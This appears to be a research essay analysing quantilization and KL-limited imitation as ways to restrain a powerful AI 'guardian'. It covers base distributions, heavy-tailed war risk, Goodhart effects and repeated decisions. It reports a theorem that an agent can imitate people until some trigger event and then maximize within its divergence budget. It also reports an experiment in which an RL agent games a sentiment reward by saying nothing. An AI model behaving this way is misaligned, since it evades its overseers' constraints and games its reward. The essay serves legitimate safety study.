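| Weapons inspectors | Visiting sites, counting materials, fitting seals and cameras | Oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1990s, while US intelligence used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping |
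| Public health officers | Tracing contacts, inspecting premises, isolating a few patients | Confined Mary Mallon, a New York cook who carried typhoid without symptoms, for about 26 years |
| Police | Patrolling, questioning, searching, arresting | In the FBI's COINTELPRO programme (1956–1971), spied on civil rights leaders and tried to discredit them |
| Wartime governments | Censoring, rationing, conscripting, detaining | In the United States, forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes and detained them, though most were citizens |
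| A panel asked what it would do | Discussing imaginary cases | None |

Weapons inspectors look like the mildest choice, but they have also had the least power. The UN's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and could not return for almost four years. A guardian that imitated them closely might report a hidden laboratory without shutting it down.

The choice of group matters because a guardian with q at 0.1 can be up to ten times as likely to choose an action as the group it imitates, whichever group that is. In the four-level example, health officials would choose universal surveillance once in 1,000 decisions, so the guardian has a 1% chance of choosing it. If police would choose it in 2% of cases and a wartime government in 10%, the guardian's chance would be 20% if it imitated the police and 100% if it imitated the government.

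Pooling the groups doesn't help much. If the pool is 99% health officials and 1% wartime governments, universal surveillance rises from 0.1% to about 0.2% of the base distribution, and the guardian's chance of choosing it doubles.

A group's habits also change with its circumstances. At the start of 2020, a base distribution built from health officials' actions over the previous fifty years would have given almost no weight to confining whole countries. By April, governments had told about half of humanity to stay at home, often on the advice of those same officials. A guardian may therefore do too little in an emergency if its base distribution comes from quiet years, or act too harshly in quiet years if it comes from emergencies.

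The builders would also struggle to distinguish what people would refuse to do from what they merely couldn't do. A police chief with 500 officers has never watched every resident of a city, perhaps on principle and perhaps because 500 officers can't. Courts, budgets and reluctant colleagues restrain officials too. If the builders record what officials do in their own jobs, the records will reflect these restraints but include little about a guardian's job. The builders could instead ask what officials would do with a guardian's sensors and robots, but most of the restraints would then be gone, and nobody has observed officials with that much power.

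The guardian's knowledge causes a similar difficulty. Health officers seldom raid a laboratory because of a tip, since most tips are wrong. A guardian might have evidence that is right 99 times in 100. If it raids as rarely as officers do, it will ignore real plots. If it tries to respond as officers would to evidence that good, it has to guess what they would do, because they hardly ever get such evidence.

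A panel is the only one of the five sources that the builders can show the guardian's evidence and question about its actual situation. This makes the panel the most relevant source, but perhaps not the most reliable. Its members don't have to carry out the order or face the people it affects, so what they say they would do may differ from what they would do in office.

### "Issue an order"

Even after the builders choose a group, the probability of an action depends on how they describe it. Suppose health officers order a laboratory to close in 1 of every 100 decisions. If the guardian's list of possible actions has a single entry called "issue a closure order", that entry has a base probability of 1%, whether the order covers one laboratory or every laboratory in the world. With q at 0.1, the guardian may choose the entry up to 10% of the time. It then has to decide which laboratories to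 close, for how long, and what happens to anyone who disobeys. If it settles those details by maximizing expected utility, it is a maximizer for everything the description leaves out. ("Hire someone to deal with it" is an ordinary act that leaves out even more.)

A fuller description fixes that example. No officer has closed 50,000 laboratories on the same morning, so an entry that states the number would have a probability close to zero. But if the description includes every detail, no action has a precedent, because no officer has sent exactly this letter to this laboratory on this date. The record then gives no probabilities, and they have to be estimated from similar cases.

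The sensible compromise is to describe actions only by the features that affect how much harm they do. The builders must then know which features those are. One attraction of quantilization was that it didn't require them to list hidden harms, but choosing a description requires part of that list.

Treating an action as a complete sequence of words or keystrokes would avoid the gaps, because no details would remain for the guardian to fill in. "Close all laboratories" and "close this laboratory" would then be different actions, as they would be for a language model.

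The same order can have different effects depending on who sends it. When an official orders laboratories to close, some appeal, some delay, and a few ignore the order. When a guardian with an army of robots sends the same order, every laboratory may close within the hour. The quantilizer's guarantee limits harm to 1/q times the harm that the base distribution's actions would do if *the guardian* took them, but the officials' record shows only the harm those actions did when officials took them. If an order does a hundred times as much harm when it comes from the guardian, a ceiling on harm that the builders estimate from that record will be a hundred times too low.

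### When the prediction leaves no spread

Since the record is incomplete, the builders would probably train a predictor to estimate what officials would do. If the predictor is very good, the guardian may do little more than imitate one official. Given a particular official and a full account of the situation, the predictor might assign a 99.9% probability to her inspecting the laboratory. With q at 0.1, at least 99% of the quantilizer's choices will then be to inspect, even if every alternative scores better. A weaker predictor would spread its probabilities more widely, but much of the extra spread would come from its own uncertainty rather than from variety in what officials do.

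The builders could restore some spread by asking what the official would do if she had read the options in a different order, if the room were slightly colder, or if some random word had just come to mind. People often miss a good plan because they didn't happen to think of it, and these small changes bring such plans back. They can also make decisions worse, since a colder room is a poor reason to choose a different public health measure. Sampling from many officials gives a more meaningful spread, because it reflects real differences of judgement, but it also includes the judgement of the most reckless official in the sample.

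Language models are an obvious candidate for the predictor, but recent comparisons suggest that they lack human variety. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that language-model agents drift towards rational, profit-maximizing choices, while people's choices are noisier and more varied. Rewording the task and supplying examples of human behaviour brought the models closer to people, but nothing the researchers tried reproduced the full variety. They suggest that training favours likely, low-variance outputs, and that sampling settings that favour likely words reduce the variety further.

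*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how people and models allocate scarce kidneys. The models were more deterministic than people and lacked their indecision. The paper links this to earlier evidence that models exaggerate majority views, and to another finding that small changes in a prompt can substantially alter a model's answers. A guardian's base distribution might therefore depend on how the question is phrased.

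Language models can agree with people on average and still lack their variety. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared experts and language models on the same decisions about disability benefits. The experts granted the benefit only slightly more often, but the models' scores on a scale of intellectual humility varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 2, compared with 8 for the experts.

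*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models often did better than people on its decision tasks, and reached their decisions by a fundamentally different process. This counts against using models as stand-ins for people in the base distribution, which is supposed to contain behaviour that people already trust. A model that decides better than people, and by a different process, does not provide a sample of that behaviour. Newer models may imitate people more faithfully, though developers have little reason to train a model to reproduce the noise in human decisions.

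Prompting can also greatly weaken the guarantee. Ryan Carey points out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a model of human-like text acts as a quantilizer with q equal to the chance that a human would write the prompt. Suppose the prompt begins "Here is how the most successful official in history stopped the plague", and those words would appear in one in a billion human documents. The model's continuation could then be up to a billion times as likely as in ordinary human writing. The builders might think they were sampling from the whole base distribution when the prompt had already restricted them to a tiny fraction of it.

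### What a predictor can't rule out

A common way to restrain a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to get a high reward, is to train a predictor on trusted behaviour and require the agent to stay close to its predictions. The predictor can predict too narrow a range of familiar choices and still assign some probability to things that people would never do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that a powerful agent can exploit this probability.

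They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide the agent's probability of taking each course of action by the predictor's, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the courses the agent takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always follows a course to which the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a divergence of about 10 nats.

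An agent can closely match a predictor of human actions and still do things the humans never would. Suppose health officials would never seal off a city, and the predictor gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000. It is still an excellent predictor of the officials. An agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from it, and seals off a city once in 1,000 decisions. Because the officials would never do that, the agent's divergence from them is infinite. Training doesn't remove this discrepancy, because it penalizes a predictor heavily for ruling out actions people take and only lightly for allowing actions they don't take.

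The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor, which considers every program that might be generating the officials' behaviour. It halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, then updates the weights as it observes the officials. For any program that imitates the officials, there is a slightly longer one that imitates them until some event happens and then starts maximizing a given utility function. Until then, the two programs make identical predictions, so observation cannot change their relative weights. If the second is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first.

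When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives a probability of at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> to the maximizer's whole course of action. If Δ were 20, this would be about 1 in a million. The agent can now follow that course for the rest of its life, and its total divergence from the predictor will be at most Δ bits. The extra length Δ depends on how many bits it takes to describe the utility function, the event and how near to the maximum the agent should get, plus a fixed amount for the code that searches for plans. It doesn't depend on how decent the officials are or how long the agent acts.

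More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, more simple events have already happened, so those that haven't are harder to find and Δ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. One reason is that new dates keep arriving, and some, like the first day of the year 10,000, have very short descriptions. An agent could even imitate people faithfully until such an event and then use all of its permitted divergence at once.

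Other measures of closeness may do worse. The paper also considers total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities instead of comparing their ratios. Under that limit, only the actions that maximize utility become more likely, even if the agent's designers have a perfect model of the people. A limit on ratios at least rules out any action that has zero probability in the base distribution.

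These results matter for a guardian because much of its work would involve responding to unprecedented events. The first engineered plague, or the first AI that copies itself onto other people's machines, would be simple to describe, but no record of official behaviour would contain an example.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

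Mixtral was also the predictor that the agent had to stay close to. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and built its network so that it could not exceed the limit. They had first tried the industry's usual method, a fixed penalty for each token, but the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

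The agents learned to say nothing to the student, though they could have learned to be kind. If the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply was often empty too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty lines are short, so an agent could fit many of them into one conversation and collect 0.5 each time. The agent with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The agent with 10 nats couldn't establish silence as reliably, but it used almost all of its nats trying.

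The agent used most of the budget in the first few replies. After several empty lines in a row, Mixtral itself assigns a high probability to another, so continuing uses almost none of the budget. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the share of empty lines stayed about the same with 10 nats and increased with 20. A longer conversation therefore doesn't make an agent with a fixed budget more human-like.

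The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

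Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. They didn't measure how often real teachers fall silent, so their doubt rests on judgement.

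The experiment shows an agent steering a predictor into a simple pattern that people seldom follow, for a small one-time penalty. It doesn't show the catastrophe in the theorem. The researchers say the systems were too weak for that, and that the theorem's dangerous policies are simple because they earn the most reward, while silence is simple for a different reason. Mixtral also isn't an ideal predictor, which would weigh every possible program.

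### From divergence to quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues call quantilization "closely related" to the method they studied, but they didn't test a quantilizer, so what follows is an inference. If a guardian samples from a predictor of officials instead of from the officials themselves, the factor 1/q applies to the predictor's probabilities. Suppose officials would never poison a city's water to stop a plague, but the predictor gives that action a chance of 1 in 10,000 in a situation nobody has seen before. Sampling from the officials themselves would keep the probability at zero, but with q at 0.1, a guardian sampling from the predictor may poison the water once in 1,000 decisions.

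How serious this is depends on q. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's 3.3 bits of selection equal a divergence of 2.3 nats from its base distribution. This limit is much tighter than either budget in the experiment. If a predictor assigns a course of action a probability of 1 in 22,000, such a quantilizer can raise it to at most about 1 in 2,200. The theorem's maximizing course would probably be far less likely still, because a planner's code takes many bits to describe.

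But the job may require a smaller q. Shutting down the secret AI project required a q of one in a million, which corresponds to a divergence of 13.8 nats and falls between the two budgets in the experiment. At that q, the quantilizer could reliably choose courses that nobody would ever take, provided the predictor gave them a total probability of one in a million and the utility function ranked them highest. The leftover probability that a predictor gives such courses is therefore a minor problem if the guardian selects mildly, but it could be fatal if the guardian must do something people almost never do.

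### Imitators that ask for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a predictor that deliberately underestimates probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the idea in the design of an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and takes, for each action, the lowest probability that any of them gives. These estimates add up to less than 100% whenever the models disagree, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the person to choose.

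Suppose a guardian has three equally plausible models of a health official who is responding to a new virus. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the laboratory | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Inspect the laboratory | 40% | 49% | 45% | 44.7% | 40% |
| Watch everyone in the country | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the official | – | – | – | – | 10% |

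An ordinary predictor averages its models' estimates, so a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could watch everyone about 3% of the time. The cautious imitator gives that action zero probability because two of its models do. As long as the true model of the official is in the set, the lowest estimate for any action can't exceed the official's real probability of taking it. Anything that stays close to the imitator then stays at least as close to the official. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer would recover its original guarantee if it never gave an action more than 1/q times the lowest estimate, though nobody seems to have built one.

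Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrated their imitator with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and she includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That gives about half a million possible models of her. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching the right probabilities. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked her for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

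They also proved that the probability of asking shrinks over time, although it may never reach zero, and that events which would be very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. This last guarantee is loose, because as an event becomes rarer under the person, its probability under the imitator may fall far more slowly. The guarantee also requires that an action has the same effect whether the person or the imitator takes it, which isn't true of a closure order backed by robots.

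The imitator has practical problems too. The guarantees hold only if one of its models is exactly right about the person, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic. Running the full method would take far too much computation, and nobody has found a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might serve as the plausible set. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

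A perfect imitator would also do no better than the person it copies. Cohen and Hutter's earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describes an agent that pursues a reward cautiously and asks a mentor for help less and less often. They expect it to do at least as well as the mentor and argue informally that it would often do better. Combining the cautious imitator with an optimizer should have a similar advantage, and Cohen and colleagues hope for results that are "decently-superhuman" but not the best possible.

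A guardian could partly make up for the missing record by asking for help. Each time it asked, someone would have to decide what to do with a guardian's evidence and powers, and over the years those decisions would become a record of people doing the job. The decisions would be only as good as the information behind them, most of which would come from the guardian. The guardian would also ask most often in its first few emergencies, when its models of people differed most, and a plague might spread while a committee decided what to do.

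## Does the guarantee hold when interventions can do rare but enormous harm?

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its average hidden harm to 1/q times the average for the people it imitates. But rare disasters can account for almost all of that average. A guardian's work might include raids, blockades and forced closures, any of which could start a war. The guarantee still holds in such cases, but its limit may be too high to be useful.

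### When the mean runs away from the median

Harms are heavy-tailed when rare, very large cases dominate their average. A standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest harm is m deaths, the chance that a harm exceeds x deaths is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)<sup>a</sup>

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The median harm is m × 2<sup>1/a</sup>. The mean is m × a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. In the table, m is 1,000 deaths, and the last column caps each harm at 8 billion deaths.

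| Tail exponent | Median | Mean | Mean with a limit of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1.5 | 1,590 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,880 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | Infinite | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | Infinite | 5.7 million |

When the exponent is 1, harms ten times as large are ten times as rare. Harms between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths therefore add about 2,300 deaths to the mean, and each higher tenfold range adds the same amount, without end. When the exponent is below 1, each tenfold range adds more than the one before.

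No real disaster can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite. But with an exponent of 0.5, the mean is still about 1,400 times the median and depends mostly on that limit. Lowering the limit to 80 million deaths would reduce the mean from 5.7 million to about 565,000 without changing the median.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights had their real average of 1.7 metres but followed a power law, as in a Pareto distribution, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see long runs of tiny people, then a giant who changed the average completely.

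### An intervention that starts a war

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the interventions officials ordinarily make starts a war that kills 100 million people, and that the guardian's utility function doesn't count war deaths. The officials' interventions then cause an average of 10,000 war deaths each. With q at 0.01, the upper bound for the guardian is 100 times as high, or a million expected war deaths per intervention. Unless an intervention saves more than a million lives on average, we can't conclude from the guarantee that intervening is better than doing nothing.

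The limit on probability is much more useful, because it doesn't depend on the size of the harm. With q at 0.01, the chance that an intervention starts the war is at most 1 in 100, whether the war would kill 100 million people or 8 billion. Builders who can't estimate the average harm can still limit the chance of a disaster. To keep that chance at or below 1 in 1,000 in this example, they need a q of at least 0.1.

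The builders do need to know the size of the harm to weigh it against the guardian's benefits. In the four-level pandemic example, suppose the officials' choice for the year carries the same 1 in 10,000 chance of war and no other hidden harm. The table shows the most deaths the builders could expect from the pandemic and the war together.

| Deaths if the war happens | q = 1 (imitation) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Best of the three |
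|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7.3 million | 740,000 | 170,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 7.3 million | 830,000 | 1.1 million | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 7.4 million | 1.7 million | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 8.1 million | 8.7 million | 80 million | 1 |

The officials' behaviour and the chance of war are the same in every row. Only the size of the war changes, and this determines whether the guardian should select strongly, mildly or not at all.

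If the builders added war deaths to the utility function, the guardian would avoid interventions it expected to start a war. The hidden harms would still include wars it failed to foresee and disasters nobody had thought to list.

### How heavy-tailed are wars?

Researchers have estimated the tail exponent for wars that broke out, but not for interventions that might start one. Clauset used battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and killings by some dictatorships, and counted civilian deaths too. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) draws on several modern databases, and *How bad could a war get* reviews six papers and a book. The table converts all these results to the tail exponent a.

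| Source | What the estimate covers | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 51 interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths | 0.67 |
| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Three databases of wars and battles | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| *How bad could a war get* | Earlier published estimates | 0.35 to 0.74 |

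González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, also found an exponent below 1 in every set of wars he examined. If these curves continued forever, the average number of deaths per war would be infinite.

A heavy tail makes a small increase in probability much more serious. Suppose officials have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills more than a million people, and the deaths follow Clauset's exponent of 0.53. With q at 0.1, the guardian could have the same 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills more than 77 million. If the exponent were 3, the figure would be about 2.2 million.

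The evidence for a power law is weaker than the agreement among these estimates suggests. According to *How bad could a war get*, only two of the studies it reviewed tried other distributions, and these distributions also fitted the data. One of them, the lognormal, has a finite mean. Most of the studies also used the same database, so they aren't independent.

However, the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic war is not absurdly high. Under the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's estimates, reported in *How bad could a war get*, any war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War. If 1 in 100 interventions started a war, 1 in 20,000 would lead to one of that size.

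It may also be hard to recognise these interventions in advance. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They found that wars become very large by escalating, and that fighting can become 10 or even 100 times as deadly from one year to the next. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but very large wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, Braumoeller calls the deadliest wars "a lot more ordinary than we would think". If he is right, a guardian can't avoid them just by ruling out interventions that look extraordinary.

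### A clean record proves little

The builders would have to estimate the officials' average harm from a record of past interventions. In the example, the true average is 10,000 lives per intervention. A record of 1,000 interventions has about a 90% chance of containing no war, in which case the builders would estimate an average of zero. If it contained one war, they would estimate 100,000, ten times too high. Even a record of 10,000 interventions has a 37% chance of containing no war.

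The average of many such records would be correct, but the builders have only one, and it will probably understate the risk. Even after 1,000 interventions without a war, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of wars is about 3 per 1,000 interventions. At that rate, with q at 0.01, the guardian's chance of starting a war could be as high as 30% per intervention.

Historical data on war has the same weakness. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a "shadow mean", the average death toll when rare, enormous wars missing from the record are included in proportion to their probability. They transformed the data to remove the upper limit set by world population, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and transformed the result back. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. The shadow mean was between 1.85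 and 2.9 times the recorded average, depending on the smallest conflict they included. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the true mean at three or more times the recorded one. These corrections depend on the fitted curve being right for wars larger than any in history.

A long quiet period also does not show that the danger has fallen. Clauset counted only five wars from 1940 to 2003 with at least 26,625 battle deaths. In simulations where the risk of war never changed, 62% of histories had a period at least that long and that peaceful. The same model gives a 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became good evidence of a lasting change. A base distribution drawn from a few decades of official decisions could likewise look safe because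 those decades happened to be quiet.

### Butterfly effects

The war example assumes that hidden effects are always harmful. Jessica Taylor worried about "butterfly effects", which would make most ordinary actions either very good or very bad in the long run. If an inspector delays a train, for example, two strangers might meet, and their grandchild might start a war or prevent one.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary actions eventually causes a billion deaths, and another 1 in 1,000 prevents a billion. When officials act, the two effects cancel out on average. For a guardian with q at 0.1, the guarantee caps the chance of taking one of the harmful actions at 1 in 100, but it lets the chance of taking one of the beneficial ones fall to zero. In that worst case, the guardian would cause an average of 10 million deaths per action.

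This can happen only if the score is connected to the hidden effects. If it isn't, the best-scoring tenth of actions contains harmful and beneficial ones in the usual proportions, and their effects still cancel out. A connection is plausible for a guardian. For example, secrecy about dangerous research might lower this year's risk of a pandemic but also prevent discoveries that would save far more people later.

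Ryan Carey's 2019 analysis shows that even slight selection can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the largest hidden benefit of any action is a billion lives, and the officials' hidden harms and benefits average out to zero. By his formula, a guardian that discards only the worst-scoring 1% of plans (q = 0.99) could lose about 10 million lives per action, because the discarded plans might include the ones with the huge benefits. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only pure imitation still guarantees a limit on how badly things can go.

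Carey took this as some support for AI that imitates human reasoning, such as a computer simulation of a brain. Such an AI could think faster than people but not better. He also wrote that a quantilizer is safe only if it doesn't make enormous unseen benefits rarer. The builders would struggle to check this, since they can't see the benefits.

In the pandemic example, pure imitation leads to about ten times as many expected deaths as setting q to 0.1. The argument for accepting those deaths may also count against training officials to make better decisions, because training changes which actions they take and so might remove some unknown, enormous benefit. Few people would reject the training on those grounds. It seems more sensible to give up selection only where there is some reason to think that high-scoring actions are more likely to do hidden harm.

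### When the score has heavy-tailed errors

Heavy tails can also affect the guardian's estimate of how good a plan is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the error. It examines what happens to V when an agent accepts only plans with very high scores.

Suppose one plan in ten is good, with a true value of 10, and the rest have a value of 0. The error in a plan's score is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x. The table shows how often the agent picks a good plan if it chooses at random from all plans that reach a minimum score.

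| Minimum score | Share of all plans that reach it | Chance that the chosen plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 18% | 55% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

Mild selection helps a great deal here, but strong selection is hardly better than choosing at random. A good plan needs an error of 990 to score 1,000, and a worthless one needs an error of 1,000. With a heavy tail, these errors are almost equally likely. If the tail is light, so that the chance of an error above x falls as e<sup>−x</sup>, an error 10 points larger is about 22,000 times less likely, and more than 99.9% of the selected plans are good at every minimum score in the table.

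Kwa and colleagues proved a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail relative to it, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average for all plans as the minimum score rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They note that the theorem could model a satisficer that takes "random acceptable actions". It also applies to a quantilizer as q shrinks.

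The theorem's outcome is milder than its name suggests. The agent does no better and no worse than the people it imitates, because the error is independent of the true value. The result could be much worse if plans with large errors also tend to do hidden harm. The theorem also fits a guardian that counts lives saved over the whole future better than one that counts only the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. That chance can't exceed 1, so the error can't be enormous.

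Kwa and colleagues proved that stricter selection raises the average true value without limit if a plan's true value has no upper limit and the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and independent of true value. The result requires independence. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero for plans of every quality, but only mediocre plans have any error, so the highest scores go to mediocre plans.

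They also examined the limit on KL divergence that developers use when training language models with human feedback. If scores are heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its average score by any amount while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. Suppose the original model has a 1 in a trillion chance of scoring above a million. An agent that raises this chance to 1 in 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average score, with a divergence of less than 0.002 nats. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 can't make that change, even though its divergence may be as high as 2.3 nats. It would need a q of 1 in 100 million to reach 1 in 10,000.

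### Measurements and later work

Kwa and colleagues also measured the distribution of scores from two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They tested an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling scored another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random sequences were.

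Since random samples rarely reach the extremes, they also searched for sequences that would get high scores from Starling. An agent that used the best one 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors. The researchers also didn't measure the errors in the scores directly, and they doubted that these errors are independent of true quality. They think dependent errors could explain why optimizing too hard for a reward model made answers worse in earlier experiments, even if the tails are light.

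Later work supports limiting how many times more likely an action can become. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in probability more than KL divergence does. The strictest measure depends only on the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits. They proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise, even with some heavy-tailed scores. The same holds when a system draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the best. But their proof requires tails lighter than any power law, so it doesn't cover harms distributed like the war estimates. The proven limit also applies to the measured score and doesn't guarantee any true value.

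Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so in some experiments they made the scores heavy-tailed artificially. The measured score stayed closer to a more trusted score under Rényi limits than under KL limits. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL limits when the noise is light-tailed and leaves heavy tails to future work.

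*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strength of selection to each prompt. It estimates the tail of the scores from a sample of answers, then selects strongly if the tail is light and cautiously if it is heavy. This did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, the scores have a maximum, and "heavy-tailed" here means that many answers score close to that maximum. A guardian would also find it much harder to estimate the tail of its errors from a sample, because the errors that matter most might occur once in 10,000 plans.

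Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the score itself prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can create a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading AI with a limit on its rewards and penalties has no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it exceeds the limit. Similarly, a guardian that counted no more than a million deaths from any disaster would treat a war that killed 100 million people as no worse than one that killed a million.

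## What happens to the guarantee over many decisions?

Taylor proved the quantilizer's guarantee for a single choice, but a guardian would make decisions every day for years. If it applies the rule separately to each decision with q at 0.1, no single action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it is when officials choose. But a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of n actions can become (1/q)<sup>n</sup> times as likely, which is 10<sup>20</sup> times for twenty decisions.

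Suppose officials would take each of twenty steps one time in ten, regardless of their earlier decisions. They would take all twenty about once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries, but a guardian with q = 0.1 would be certain to take all twenty if each were the best-scoring option when it came up. The guarantee can stop limiting risk after only a few decisions. If officials had a one in a million chance of causing some catastrophe step by step, six decisions at q = 0.1 could make it certain. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

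### Taylor's two games

Taylor showed the difference with two simple games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is one eighth.

If the player quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. If the player quantilizes the two games together, it picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. Many of these are uneven, such as 0.6 and 0.95.

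Suppose that a hidden cost arises only when both numbers are above 0.875. Under the base distribution, this happens 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time. Choosing each number separately makes it happen every time, which multiplies the expected cost by 64. The best eighth of pairs includes all the harmful ones, but they make up only an eighth of that group. Choosing the numbers as a pair therefore multiplies the expected cost by 8, the most the guarantee allows.

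Quantilizing pairs is safer than quantilizing each game, but it scores a little lower. The two numbers add up to 1.67 on average if the player quantilizes pairs and 1.88 if it quantilizes each game, compared with 1 if it picks at random.

### When costs simply add up

Making each choice separately doesn't weaken the guarantee if the total hidden harm is the sum of the harms from the individual decisions. Each decision's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the officials', so the same limit applies to the total, however many decisions there are. If officials cause an average of 5 hidden deaths per decision, they cause an average of 100 over twenty decisions, and a guardian with q = 0.1 causes an average of at most 1,000.

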